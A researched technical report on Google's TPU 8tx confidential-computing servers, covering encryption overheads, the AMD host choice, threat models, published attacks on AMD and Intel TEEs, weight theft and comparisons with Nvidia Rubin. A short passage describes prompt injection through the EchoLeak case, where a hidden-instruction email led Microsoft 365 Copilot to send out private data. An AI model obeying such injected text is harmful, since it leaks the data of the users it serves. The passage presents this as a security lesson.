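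After each step, the GPU copies the new tokens back to the CPU. Standard software normally starts the next step during this copy, but in confidential mode it had to wait for the copy to finish. With 64 requests to Qwen3-8B, GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57%. The tokens take up only a few hundred bytes, so almost all of the slowdown comes from the interruption.

Moving the copying to a separate background process cut the time per token from 8.7 to 5.6 milliseconds, about the same as without protection. Nemotron-3-Super, a model whose design prevents this kind of overlap even in normal mode, lost only 2–3% on standard software. This is good evidence that the lost overlap, rather than the encryption, caused most of the 34–39% loss.

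In Nvidia's confidential mode, a single CPU core encrypts the data for each GPU, which limited large transfers to about 10 gigabytes a second. Another of Asad and Grunseid's tests reached only 3.5 gigabytes a second, compared with 51.6 without protection. At these speeds, loading 70 gigabytes of weights would take 7 to 20 seconds instead of 1.4.

This delay would hardly affect a server that loads one model and runs it all day, but it recurs every time a server switches models, which is the main reason for the large losses that Martínez Ibarra and colleagues measured. Long contexts could cause the same problem if the server moves idle KV caches to the host's memory. Bringing back the 164-gigabyte cache from the earlier example would take at least 16 seconds instead of about three.

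Encrypting the traffic between GPUs reduced NVLink's bandwidth by 10–18% and made small messages take about four times as long. The effect on a model's performance depends on how the operator divides the model across GPUs. When pairs of GPUs shared MiniMax-M2.7's attention calculations, the performance loss grew from 9% with inputs of 4,000 tokens to 14.5% with 32,000. For Qwen3.5-397B, a single GPU handled each request's attention, and the loss shrank from 11% to 2% over the same range.

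Those runs produced short answers of 256 tokens. Longer answers usually reduce the loss because the most communication-heavy work happens while the model processes its input. Training involves more communication throughout, and the loss was 10–13% on eight B200s.

TDISP and IDE could remove some of this overhead. The link hardware does the encryption instead of a CPU core, and the accelerator reads private memory directly, without extra copies. None of these studies measured such a system, so they don't show whether Google's claim of a near-zero penalty for TPU 8tx is correct.

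## What is TPU 8tx, and why does it use AMD processors?

TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as TPU 8t, the training chip, in a different server and network. An AMD EPYC processor replaces Google's Axion as the host CPU, and Boardfly replaces the 3D torus. Google has not directly explained why it did not use its own processor, according to TechRadar. The most likely reason is that AMD's chips have the circuitry for confidential computing and the original Axion does not.

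### Configuration and uses

Google's product page lists no specifications for TPU 8tx, but TechRadar, citing the Taiwanese outlet INSIDE, reports 12.6 FP4 PFLOPS and 216 gigabytes of HBM per chip. Both figures match TPU 8t, and the memory bandwidth and SRAM should too, since the silicon is the same. The hosts use AMD's fifth-generation EPYC processors, code-named Turin. Dotson calls the hosts "custom", but AMD's statement mentions only its standard product line, so the custom part may be the server rather than the processor.

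Google Cloud recommends TPU 8tx for confidential inference and small-scale training. AMD's statement, which Gibson reprinted, adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which customers often do themselves. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as a bank's past fraud cases. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. TechRadar also lists distillation, which trains a smaller, cheaper model on a large model's answers.

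In *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security*, Williams (2026) names banks, insurers and health services as the intended customers and says they could train agents on private data without moving it. Otherwise, a bank might train an agent on one cluster and run it on another, and would then have to copy its customers' records to the second system and check that system's protection too.

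These jobs need few chips. A common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory per weight to store the weight, its 32-bit master copy and the running averages that guide each adjustment. Fine-tuning all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model this way takes about 1.1 terabytes, which fits on six TPU 8tx chips with a little room left for the data.

### Why does security start with the host?

A TPU needs a host CPU because it cannot receive a user's request or open a file itself. In a typical inference server, the host CPU receives the prompt, converts the text to tokens and groups the request with others. It also loads the model's weights into the TPU's HBM, starts the program that runs the model, and turns the resulting tokens back into text. In reinforcement learning, the host may also run the programs that score the model's attempts, such as tests of code the model has written.

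Google has recently given its TPUs more host capacity. Older servers had one host processor for every four TPUs, according to xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8*. ServeTheHome reports one Axion host processor for every two TPU 8i chips. The ratio for TPU 8tx is not public.

Nearly all of the host's work involves readable data. The prompt, the answer and often the weights pass through its memory, and it controls which program the TPU runs. Even a perfectly protected TPU would do little to keep data confidential if its host were an ordinary server, because the server's operator could read each prompt before it reached the TPU.

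The host also provides the attestation report and checks each TPU before giving it access to protected memory. A customer who cannot trust the host therefore cannot reliably check its TPUs. The TPU still has to protect the data in its own memory, and AMD describes this protection only as hardware isolation.

### Why not Axion?

Google had only just moved its TPUs from x86 processors to Axion. Returning to x86 for TPU 8tx means buying processors from another company and maintaining a second kind of server, so Google presumably had a strong reason.

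The trade publication The Next Platform reported on 9 November 2026 that Google chose AMD's processors because they have a built-in root of trust and encryption hardware that Axion lacks. TechRadar attributed the choice to software and testing, reporting that Google's audited system for confidential computing exists only for x86. AMD promotes x86 software compatibility in its own statement.

TechRadar bases its inference on Google's documentation for Confidential VMs, the protected virtual machines that Google rents to customers. Every configuration listed there uses AMD's SEV or Intel's TDX, and the two Axion machine types, C4A and N4A, are not listed. This confirms that Google does not offer the service on Axion, but the reason could be either missing hardware or unfinished software.

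Arm's processor designs support The Next Platform's explanation, provided that Google's TPU servers use the original Axion. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, introduced with version 9 of its instruction set, runs protected virtual machines called realms in memory that the hypervisor cannot read. This requires extra circuitry, which Arm first added to its fastest line of server cores with Neoverse V3. The original Axion uses the previous core, Neoverse V2, so it could not run realms even with a software update.

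Testing would become the main obstacle once Google had an Axion with the right circuitry. AMD says Google's security experts have reviewed its Secure Processor's firmware in depth. SEV already protects several Google services, including Confidential VMs and Confidential GKE, which manages groups of software containers. Google would have to do comparable work on Axion before asking a bank or a government to rely on it, so it could stay with AMD for some time after Axion gains the hardware.

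Software compatibility is a weaker explanation. A program compiled for x86 does not run directly on Arm, which could matter to a bank with old data-processing software or security tools that it cannot easily rebuild. But Google's TPU software already has to work with Axion in the April systems, and the code that runs on the TPU itself does not depend on the host's instruction set, so compatibility would hardly justify a separate server design.

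Using AMD has another advantage, which AMD's statement does not mention. Customers of a confidential system want evidence that Google, as the cloud operator, cannot read their data. With EPYC, an AMD-designed chip signs the host's part of that evidence, whereas if Google made the host CPU, its own chip would sign it. The advantage is only partial, because Google still makes the TPU.

### Why AMD rather than Intel, and why Turin?

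These explanations don't show why Google chose AMD over Intel, because Intel's processors also have a root of trust, memory encryption and x86 compatibility. Google supports Intel's TDX in its Confidential VMs and already combines it with an Nvidia accelerator in Google Cloud. Wang and colleagues rented that combination to test the H100. Google may have chosen AMD because of price, supply, or the readiness of each company's technology for connecting accelerators.

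Google's choice of EPYC generation is easier to explain. Turin is based on a processor family from October 2024, and AMD has a newer one, code-named Venice. TechRadar cites a ServeTheHome report that TPU 8t connects to its host through a fifth-generation PCIe link with 16 lanes. Venice supports the sixth generation, which is twice as fast, but a link runs only as fast as its slower end, so Venice would give the TPU no more bandwidth. The same report also links the choice of Turin to Google's 2027 schedule for qualifying the system (testing and approving it for use).

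A link of this kind carries about 63 gigabytes a second in each direction, roughly a hundredth of the chip's HBM bandwidth. Loading 70 gigabytes of weights over it takes at least 1.1 seconds. The link's limited bandwidth hardly matters once the weights are in HBM, but it would slow a server that often switches models or moves KV caches to the host's memory.

AMD supplies only the host processors for TPU 8tx, which are EPYC CPUs in their own sockets. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis reported market rumours that Google was working with AMD on a tenth-generation TPU, possibly with CPU cores in the same package. As TechRadar notes, TPU 8tx confirms neither part of that rumour.

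### A smaller pod with shorter routes

The Next Platform reports that a TPU 8tx pod has about half the typical latency and 1,152 chips, compared with 9,600 for TPU 8t. The chip count is credible because a TPU 8i pod, which uses the same Boardfly network, also has 1,152 chips. The pod totals in the table are the per-chip figures multiplied by the number of chips, assuming that TPU 8tx has the same memory as TPU 8t.

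| | TPU 8t pod | TPU 8tx pod | TPU 8i pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 9,600 | 1,152 | 1,152 |
| Peak compute (FP4) | 121 exaflops | 14.5 exaflops | 11.6 exaflops |
| Total HBM | 2,074 TB | 249 TB | 332 TB |
| Total HBM bandwidth | 62.7 PB/s | 7.5 PB/s | 9.9 PB/s |

The 14.5 exaflops figure is an upper limit. In a TPU 8i pod, only 1,024 of the chips are active at a time. If the same is true of TPU 8tx, a customer could use at most 12.9 exaflops.

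That is still a lot of computing power for what Google calls small-scale training. Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens. The version with 70 billion weights needed about 840 billion trillion operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. A TPU 8tx pod with 1,024 active chips, running at 40% of its peak speed for 8-bit numbers, could do that in just under four days. The smaller pod would therefore seriously limit only developers of the very largest models, who are the customers for TPU 8t.

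On TPU 8i, Boardfly's longest path is seven hops, compared with 16 in a standard torus of 1,024 chips. The figure for TPU 8tx could be higher, because Google designed its silicon for a torus, where each chip needs six links. Boardfly uses four links per chip to connect to other boards, which would leave a six-link chip only two for the other three chips on its board. The four chips would then form a ring, with opposite corners two hops apart. A message can cross up to four boards, and each could add a hop, so the longest path could grow to 11 hops, little better than the 12 of a twisted torus. TPU 8t may have a spare link or be able to divide one, in which case the longest path would still be seven hops.

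TPU 8i's low latency also comes partly from its Collectives Acceleration Engine. TPU 8t's silicon lacks that engine, so TPU 8tx should benefit from the shorter routes but not from the engine's faster addition of results.

### Twice as fast as what?

Reuters reported Google's claim that TPU 8tx can run up to twice as fast as its predecessor with virtually no performance trade-off. That predecessor is TPU 8t, since Williams and TechRadar both report the claim as up to two times lower latency than TPU 8t. The two use the same silicon, and the network explains how TPU 8tx could respond sooner.

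Lower latency means a message or a response takes less time, but it does not necessarily double throughput, the amount of work a system finishes each second. Peak compute and memory bandwidth per chip have not changed, so a server already busy with many users would not produce twice as many tokens.

The claim also closely resembles Google's April claim that Boardfly improves latency by up to 50%, which is equivalent to two times lower latency. Google may be applying that earlier network estimate to TPU 8tx rather than reporting a new test of the whole system.

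For most models, the improvement in response time is likely to be well short of twofold. As a rough calculation, assume that communication time falls in proportion to the longest path, from 16 hops to seven. Communication would then have to account for 89% of the original response time for the total to halve. Compared with a full TPU 8t pod, whose longest path is an estimated 33 hops, the share would still have to be 63%. The 16-hop comparison, with 1,024 chips, is more useful because few customers would spread one model over a pod's 9,600 chips to answer questions.

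The second half of the claim, that protection causes almost no slowdown, needs a separate test because a faster network could hide a slowdown from encryption. For example, if Boardfly alone made a task 2.2 times as fast and encryption then slowed it by 9%, TPU 8tx would still be twice as fast as TPU 8t. To measure the slowdown, Google would have to run the same model on the same TPU 8tx with the protection on and off. Neither Williams nor TechRadar describes such a test, or gives the model, the number of users or the input length behind Google's claim.

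The way TPUs work makes it plausible that the slowdown is small. In Asad and Grunseid's synthetic test on Nvidia's chips, bundling the host's commands removed most of the delay those commands caused. Google's compiler can usually turn a whole generation step into one program, which the host starts with very few commands. Direct access to protected memory should also avoid the extra copying in Nvidia's system.

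Some overhead would remain because the host still has to collect new tokens after each step, and badly timed copies caused some of the largest performance losses in Asad and Grunseid's tests. Any encryption of the traffic between TPUs would also add delay. The slowdown could therefore be close to zero for a large model with many users but noticeable for a small model that has to answer quickly.

### How well does a training chip generate text?

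The main weakness of TPU 8t's silicon for inference is its memory, which the network does not improve. The chip has 24% less HBM bandwidth than TPU 8i, 25% less HBM capacity and a third of the SRAM. Generating text depends mostly on memory, so TPU 8tx should usually be slower than TPU 8i when the network is not the bottleneck.

TPU 8tx's smaller memory adds to the disadvantage of its lower bandwidth. The earlier example model has 70 gigabytes of weights and needs a 21-gigabyte cache for each user with 128,000 tokens of context. One TPU 8tx chip has room for the weights and six users, and one TPU 8i has room for the weights and ten users. The time needed to read this data from memory limits the TPU 8tx chip to about 200 tokens a second and the TPU 8i to 308, so TPU 8tx produces 35% less. If eight chips share one copy of the model, the weights take up a smaller part of the memory and the gap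 narrows to about 25%.

TPU 8tx is a poor fit for very long contexts. Serving one user with a million-token context takes 234 gigabytes of memory for the cache and weights, which fits on a single TPU 8i but not on a single TPU 8tx. A customer with both very long inputs and very sensitive data would want a TPU 8i Max with the protection of TPU 8tx, but Google has not announced such a system.

TPU 8tx does better when the input is long and the answer is short, because its 25% higher peak compute speeds up reading. Suppose a hospital wants 500-token summaries of 50,000-token patient records and runs 16 requests at a time on the example model. At peak 8-bit speed and full memory bandwidth, each patient would take about two seconds of chip time on either chip, because TPU 8tx's faster reading makes up for its slower writing.

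The same trade-off applies to reinforcement learning, which alternates between generating attempts and adjusting the weights. If generation took 80% of the time on TPU 8i, the whole job would take about 21% longer on TPU 8t's silicon. If generation took 50% of the time, the job would take about 6% longer. These estimates ignore the network and assume that memory limits generation and arithmetic limits the adjustments.

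The training chip is a reasonable compromise for a customer who wants both training and inference on private data. It is less convincing for confidential inference alone, even though Google lists that use first. Its higher compute would help most with fine-tuning, and its SparseCores could help a bank or retailer train recommendation models on customer records.

### Is it the first confidential TPU?

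AMD calls TPU 8tx the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI and computing infrastructure at Google Cloud, makes the same claim in AMD's statement. Google's documentation supports the claim, since TechRadar found in mid-November that customers could not attach TPUs to Confidential VMs. The restriction also suggests that TPU 8tx was not yet open to ordinary customers, although AMD said its processors were "now powering" the system.

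Only Google makes TPUs, so the first cloud TPU with this protection is first only among Google's own TPUs. Cloud customers could already rent Nvidia GPUs with confidential computing, including from Google.

The word "cloud" also excludes Google's own services. In November 2025 Google launched Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models for phone features and combines TPUs with an AMD-based trusted execution environment. Google had therefore already used TPUs with AMD's protection before it offered the combination to customers, which is another plausible reason it chose AMD again.

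## How far can the protection in TPU 8tx be trusted?

AMD designed its protection to keep out other cloud customers, hacked host software and cloud staff who work remotely. It protects much less against someone who can open the server, and hardly at all against the companies that make the chips. Researchers have broken it on similar machines with less than $1,000 of equipment. Google hasn't answered most of the important security questions about TPU 8tx.

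### Who might attack it?

The table lists the main threats to a bank that uses TPU 8tx to run a model on its customers' records.

| Threat | What the attacker might try | Does confidential computing aim to stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Another cloud customer | Break out of its own virtual machine and read the bank's | Yes |
| Compromised host system | Use the hypervisor to read or change the bank's data | Yes |
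| Cloud administrator | Do the same with legitimate access to the host | Yes, if the administrator works remotely |
| Someone with physical access | Remove parts or attach equipment to the server | Only in part |
| Hardware maker | Build in or approve a way around the protection | No |
| Government with power over the operator | Order the operator or hardware maker to help | Only in part |

The first three rows describe the core of the technology. AMD says the host system, hypervisors and other workloads cannot access data inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). In Gibson's report, Mark Lohmeyer of Google Cloud described a similar aim for TPU 8tx, saying customers need their data to stay private "even from the underlying infrastructure".

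A thief who pulls out a memory module gets only encrypted data, but someone who attaches equipment to a running server may get much more.

Users of any design have to trust the hardware maker. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a chip has to calculate on readable data, so whoever designs and builds it could add a hidden way to copy that data out. The paper's authors work for NCC Group, a British security company that Google hired to audit its earlier TPU service for phones. Users of TPU 8tx have to trust two makers, AMD for the host and Google for the TPU.

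In AMD's design, each virtual machine's memory key is random and stays inside the processor, so AMD has no list of keys to hand over. But AMD controls the firmware and the certificates that mark a chip as genuine, and misusing either could expose the data just as effectively. InfoQ (2025) quotes an online commenter who warned that the manufacturer "holds the keys" and could share access, which is not quite right for this design.

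Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American company controls, even on servers abroad. If Google holds only encrypted records and the bank holds the key, Google has nothing readable to give them. But a government might try to make AMD or Google sign altered firmware, which the bank's checks would probably accept.

### Attacks on similar hardware

In September 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM, an attack that uses a circuit board costing less than $50. The attacker fits the board between the processor and its memory. It behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects some memory accesses so that the processor receives the wrong encrypted data. The attack exposed protected data on Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE. On AMD's SEV-SNP, it let an attacker obtain a valid attestation report for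 a virtual machine with a hidden backdoor.

That board works only with DDR4 memory, and the EPYC processors in TPU 8tx use the newer DDR5. But a month later, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, which works on DDR5. Their equipment cost less than $1,000 and recorded the encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory. Because repeated values produce repeated encrypted results, the researchers could recover secret keys from the recording.

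The TEE.fail researchers recovered the keys that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports, as well as a signing key from a virtual machine on an AMD server. The AMD attack worked even with Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of newer EPYC processors. Ciphertext Hiding stops the hypervisor from reading the encrypted contents of memory, but it doesn't stop someone with physical access from reading them off the memory bus, as the researchers did.

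With Intel's keys, the researchers could forge reports for machines that had no protection. This also undermined Nvidia's confidential GPUs, because without breaking into the GPU itself, they could get a customer's checks to approve a system whose GPU was running unprotected.

Both attacks require physical access to a server and control of its host software. AMD, Intel and Nvidia exclude such physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to stop, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail for that reason. The exclusion is consistent with AMD's documentation, but many customers who read that data stays "protected in use" will not know about it.

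In Google's own data centres, guards and access controls make such an attack difficult. The risk is greater elsewhere, and TechRadar reports that selected customers will be able to install TPU 8tx in their own data centres. Lohmeyer says the protection makes it less likely that staff who handle the servers could access sensitive data, even on another company's premises. That is true of a technician who steals a memory module, but an operator who controls the host software and can spend days alone with the server is the kind of attacker that AMD excludes.

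When a bank runs an AI developer's model on its own premises, the developer is the party at risk, because the bank's staff could try to copy the model's weights. The bank has no reason to attack its own records there.

The host is probably the easiest physical target in TPU 8tx. A TPU's HBM is inside the chip's package, so an attacker cannot simply fit a board between the chip and its memory. But an attacker who could forge the host's attestation report might not need to touch the TPU, because the developer's key service could send the key for the weights to a machine the attacker controls.

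Some published attacks need no physical access. In October 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich described RMPocalypse, a flaw in how AMD's processors set up the table that records who owns each page of memory. A malicious hypervisor could corrupt the table and defeat the protection. The flaw affected several generations of EPYC, including the one in TPU 8tx. Earlier that year, Google's security researchers disclosed that someone with administrator access could load onto AMD chips forged microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor.

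AMD's promise covered both of these flaws, unlike the physical attacks, and AMD issued fixes. Customers therefore have good reason to reject any machine whose attestation report shows old firmware. Google's discovery supports AMD's point that its security technology gets close scrutiny from Google, but it also shows that serious flaws can go unreported for years.

### What has Google said about TPU 8tx?

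TechRadar notes that key security details remain unpublished. Google Cloud's product page recommends the system for governments and regulated companies but does not mention memory encryption, attestation or audits. The table shows what a customer would need to know and what Google and AMD have disclosed.

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Does the system encrypt host memory and data on its way to the TPU? | Yes, according to AMD |
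| Does it encrypt the TPU's own memory? | None; AMD mentions only "hardware isolation" |
| Does it encrypt the links between TPUs? | None |
| Does each TPU prove its identity and settings? | Partly; AMD describes a check but not what the customer can see |
| Can outsiders inspect the software? | None |
| Has an independent company audited the design? | No published audit |

Only the first question has a clear answer, and it comes from AMD. 박 also reports that the system encrypts data in the CPU's memory and on its way to the TPU, and protects it at the hardware level during the TPU's calculations. Dotson describes a secure enclave built into the hardware but does not say whether it covers the TPU's memory or the network.

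**Memory and links.** Unencrypted HBM might not be a serious weakness, because the memory sits inside the package, where it is hard to reach, and the hardware can block access from outside. The links between chips are more exposed because many run through cables, and they carry intermediate results that may reveal something about the input.

Encrypting those links would probably slow the system, as it did with Nvidia's GPUs in Asad and Grunseid's tests. Google could more easily achieve the near-zero performance penalty it claims if TPU 8tx left its links unencrypted, so customers should ask about link encryption and the performance penalty together.

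**Attestation.** AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* (2026) shows the protected boundary extending to accelerators that support TDISP. Neither that document nor TechRadar's account of how the host checks each TPU makes clear whether TPU 8tx customers receive signed evidence from each TPU or must accept the result of a check they cannot see.

Google has disclosed more about its confidential GPU machines. Google Cloud says its G4 machines, which combine the same generation of EPYC with Nvidia GPUs, encrypt data travelling between the CPU and GPU. It also quotes a customer, Vertebrae, that needed hardware-signed attestation for both processors. A bank should expect equivalent evidence for a TPU.

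The protection also depends on which version of AMD's technology the host uses. TechRadar refers only to SEV, the name of both the whole family and its original version. The original encrypts memory but lacks the protection against tampering that SEV-SNP adds. Google Cloud's *Release notes* list SEV, not SEV-SNP, for its C4D machines, which use fifth-generation EPYC processors.

For SEV machines, Google Cloud's attestation service relies on a virtual Trusted Platform Module, a software version of a chip that records which software a machine has started. Google provides the virtual module, so the evidence would depend on Google in a way that a report signed by AMD's hardware does not. TPU 8tx probably uses SEV-SNP, because AMD's method for giving accelerators direct access to protected memory builds on it, but Google has not confirmed this.

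**Software and audits.** The best available evidence comes from Private AI Compute, the phone service that already combines TPUs with AMD's protection. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) claims that the service's "hardened TPU platform" has privacy and security properties "comparable to a typical TEE". Nobody can open a command line on those machines, and they prove their state using Titan, Google's security chip. Google publishes digests of the service's software, which outsiders can use to recognize a program but not to see what it does. Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

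NCC Group's audit of that service took 100 person-days in 2025. The auditors reviewed the overall architecture, including the TPU platform, and tested some components in detail, but AMD's SEV-SNP platform was outside their scope. They also had to rely on Google for some checks. For example, they lacked permission to confirm that crashing programs leave no copies of user data, so Google demonstrated this over a shared screen.

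The audit's findings are encouraging for Google's general approach, but TPU 8tx has different hardware and customers. An audit of TPU 8tx would need to cover the AMD host, the TPU and the connection between them, because a flaw in any of the three could expose the data.

Google has experience meeting a customer's strict security requirements. In June 2026, Google Cloud announced that it had worked with Apple, Intel and Nvidia to run Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers in a way that met Apple's goals for security and transparency. Smaller customers have less power to demand such terms, so they depend more on what Google chooses to publish.

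### What the hardware cannot prevent

A TEE protects a program from the rest of the machine, but does not stop the program from making mistakes. Suppose a bank's agent can read customer records and send email. If the agent mistakenly emails the records to the wrong person, every security check will pass, because the agent used a tool that the bank had given it.

An attacker can cause the same leak with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model reads. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single email with hidden instructions could make the assistant send out private data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but running Copilot on confidential hardware would not have stopped such an attack. The bank's best protection is to restrict what an agent can read and where it can send data, and to require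 a person's approval for risky actions.

Ordinary software faults can also expose data. Anderson and colleagues found that Google had stopped Private AI Compute from saving full copies of memory after a crash, but that developers could still see programs' error messages. Google said it automatically removes user data from those messages, but accepted that the software that does this might have bugs.

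Attackers can also copy some of what a model has learned without stealing its weights, by training their own model on its answers to many questions, as in distillation. Some queries can even reveal part of the weights. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered an entire layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 by analysing their outputs. A TEE returns answers to anyone with permission to use the model, so developers have to detect and limit this kind of copying in other ways.

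### Does it keep model weights safe?

Model weights are an attractive target because a thief who copies them once can run the model indefinitely without the developer's safeguards. In a 2024 report, the research institute RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and recommended confidential computing alongside other measures, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them.

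The main benefit of TPU 8tx would be that a developer has to trust fewer people. A bribed administrator or a hacker with a stolen password could copy the weights from an ordinary server, but on TPU 8tx they would have to defeat the hardware as well.

NCC Group's audit supports this argument for Google's earlier system. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the system gives users "a high level of protection from malicious insiders", including administrators who abuse their control of the hypervisor. Several procedures stop any one employee from changing the central components.

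The same audit also shows that users still have to trust Google. A phone using Private AI Compute relies on a Google key store instead of checking the hardware itself. The key store relies on Borg Prime, Google's central system for scheduling work, to verify the servers. Anderson and colleagues found that Google "as a whole organization" could make Borg Prime approve a modified server that copied users' data.

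This would be a bigger problem for an AI developer that competes with Google's Gemini. The developer might trust Google's procedures to stop a rogue employee but still worry about Google's commercial interests or a government order. TPU 8tx would protect the developer better than an ordinary server would, but Google would still design the TPU and write much of its software.

An independent attestation service could remove some of that dependence. NCC Group (2025) audited a version of Confidential Space, Google's service for processing sensitive data, in which Intel checked the machines and Amazon's cloud stored the protected material. The auditors concluded that this removed the need for "implicit trust in Google". If Google allowed the same for TPU 8tx, a developer could keep its keys outside Google and have another company check the evidence, but would still have to trust the chips that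 produced it.

Even then, the protection would cover only the copy of the weights on TPU 8tx. Developers also keep weights on training clusters, in backups and on researchers' systems, and a thief will look for the least protected copy. Limiting how fast data can leave those systems is a useful second defence, and Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced such limits. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes a terabyte, so copying it at one megabyte a second would take more than 11 days, giving the developer time to notice.

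## How do the new systems compare with Nvidia's?

TPU 8i Max has about 58% of the peak compute of Rubin, Nvidia's current GPU, and about 90% of its memory bandwidth. It should therefore come closer to Rubin's speed when a model writes an answer than when it reads a long input. Nobody has published a side-by-side test of the two. The available independent TPU results are for Ironwood, the previous generation, which cost less per token than Nvidia's Blackwell chips in most like-for-like comparisons.

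### One package against another

The Rubin figures below come from Nvidia, and the figures for the MI455X, a rival GPU launched in July 2026, come from AMD. The TPU 8i Max figures are double those of the TPU 8i, and the memory capacity given for the TPU 8i Max is an assumption.

| | TPU 8i Max | Nvidia Rubin | AMD MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP4 compute | 20.2 PFLOPS | 35 PFLOPS (50 with sparsity) | 40.3 PFLOPS |
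| Peak FP8 compute | 10.1 PFLOPS | 17.5 PFLOPS | 20.1 PFLOPS |
| HBM bandwidth | 17.2 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s |
| HBM capacity | 576 GB (assumed) | 288 GB | 432 GB |
| FP4 operations per byte read | 1,170 | 1,820 | 1,730 |

Tom's Hardware compared TPU 8i Max with a Rubin rated at 50 PFLOPS and 22 terabytes a second. On those figures, Google's package has 40% of Rubin's compute and 78% of its bandwidth, but both percentages are probably too low.

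The 50 PFLOPS figure depends on sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) explains that Rubin can keep two of every four intermediate values and ignore the others. Nvidia has published no data on how this affects accuracy. Google mentions no such shortcut for its chips, so Rubin's 35 PFLOPS without sparsity is the fairer comparison.

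The bandwidth figure is out of date. Nvidia now lists 19.2 terabytes a second. In February 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia was aiming for 22 but that memory suppliers were struggling to reach it, and expected the first shipments to be closer to 20.

Bandwidth matters most when a model writes an answer. With a million-token context, the model in the earlier example reads 234 gigabytes of weights and cache for each new token. That limits a single user to about 74 tokens a second on TPU 8i Max, 82 on Rubin and 100 on the MI455X.

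TPU 8i Max could produce more total output than a single Rubin because it has more memory. Rubin has room for only one such user, while TPU 8i Max, with 576 gigabytes, could serve three and produce about 92 tokens a second in total. This advantage disappears in larger groups of chips, because two Rubin GPUs sharing one copy of the model could also serve three users, at a combined 205 tokens a second.

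Compute matters most when the model reads its input. At peak 8-bit speed, the example model would need about 2.4 minutes to read a million tokens on TPU 8i Max and 1.4 minutes on Rubin. A lawyer who uploads a large set of documents and asks one question would notice the difference. A coding agent, which takes most of its context from the cache, depends more on bandwidth.

### Formats, power and price

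Chips with the same FP4 rating can store weights in different ways. Nvidia's version of FP4, called NVFP4, adds a shared scale for every 16 weights, for an average of 4.5 bits per weight. Rubin can also store each weight as a 3-bit index into a small table of values, for an average of 3.125 bits. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, would fill about six Rubin packages in NVFP4 but only four in the table format.

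A chip that reads fewer bytes per weight can generate text faster, so Rubin's speed advantage over TPU 8i Max could be larger than its bandwidth suggests. But the new format does not shrink the KV cache, which accounts for most of the data read in long contexts, and the format's effect on accuracy will vary between models.

Google has not published the power consumption of TPU 8i Max, and Rubin's is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* cites an unofficial figure of 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, up from 1.8 originally. If Rubin uses 2.3 kilowatts, TPU 8i Max would match its compute per watt at about 1.3 kilowatts and its bandwidth per watt at about 2.1.

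Rubin may actually use less power. The same report expected 22.2 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, more than Nvidia now promises. Nvidia also says a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or one for every 2.5 kilowatts. If each GPU used 2.3 kilowatts, only 0.2 kilowatts would be left for its share of the host processors, networking and cooling, so the GPUs in that plan probably run below their maximum power.

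Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour, including hardware, electricity and the data centre. TPU 8i Max, which still has no price, would match Rubin's bandwidth per dollar at about $3.20 an hour and its compute per dollar at about $2.06. Below $2.06, it would in theory be better value on both measures.

### A pod against a rack

Customers who run large models use many chips together, so the number of chips on one fast network can matter more than the speed of each. Nvidia sells Rubin mainly in the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Nvidia Vera CPUs. NVLink, Nvidia's fast network, connects the GPUs through switches. AMD's equivalent rack is Helios.

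Google has not said how many TPU 8i Max packages will share a network, so the table gives figures for a pod of ordinary TPU 8i chips. The AMD totals are for a full Helios rack, except for bandwidth, which is 72 times the figure for one GPU.

| | TPU 8i pod | Vera Rubin NVL72 | AMD Helios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1,024 active | 72 | 72 |
| Peak FP4 compute | 10.3 exaflops | 2.5 exaflops | 2.9 exaflops |
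| Total HBM | 295 TB | 20.7 TB | 31 TB |
| Total HBM bandwidth | 8.8 PB/s | 1.4 PB/s | 1.7 PB/s |

These totals show how much hardware a single job can use before it has to cross a slower network. Four NVL72 racks would roughly match the pod's compute, but each Rubin GPU can exchange only about 0.45 terabytes a second with hardware outside its rack, compared with 3 over NVLink inside it. The totals don't measure value for money, because a pod is much larger than one rack.

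Few inference jobs need more than a rack. In NVFP4, Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.6 terabytes, which leaves an NVL72 with 19 terabytes for caches. That is enough for more than 100 caches of a million tokens each, if they are as large as the example model's. A pod has a clearer advantage when an operator wants to spread a model's experts over hundreds of chips. SemiAnalysis says this is possible on TPU pods but not on an NVL72.

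Nvidia's shorter routes do not guarantee shorter delays. Any two GPUs in an NVL72 are one switch apart, while a message in a TPU 8i pod may need seven hops. But SemiAnalysis says its forthcoming network tests show that even the older TPU torus often delivers small messages sooner than Nvidia's switches. Ibarra and colleagues report that NVLink's delay on Blackwell was several times the delay on TPUs, and that Rubin reduces it because each transfer needs fewer back-and-forth messages.

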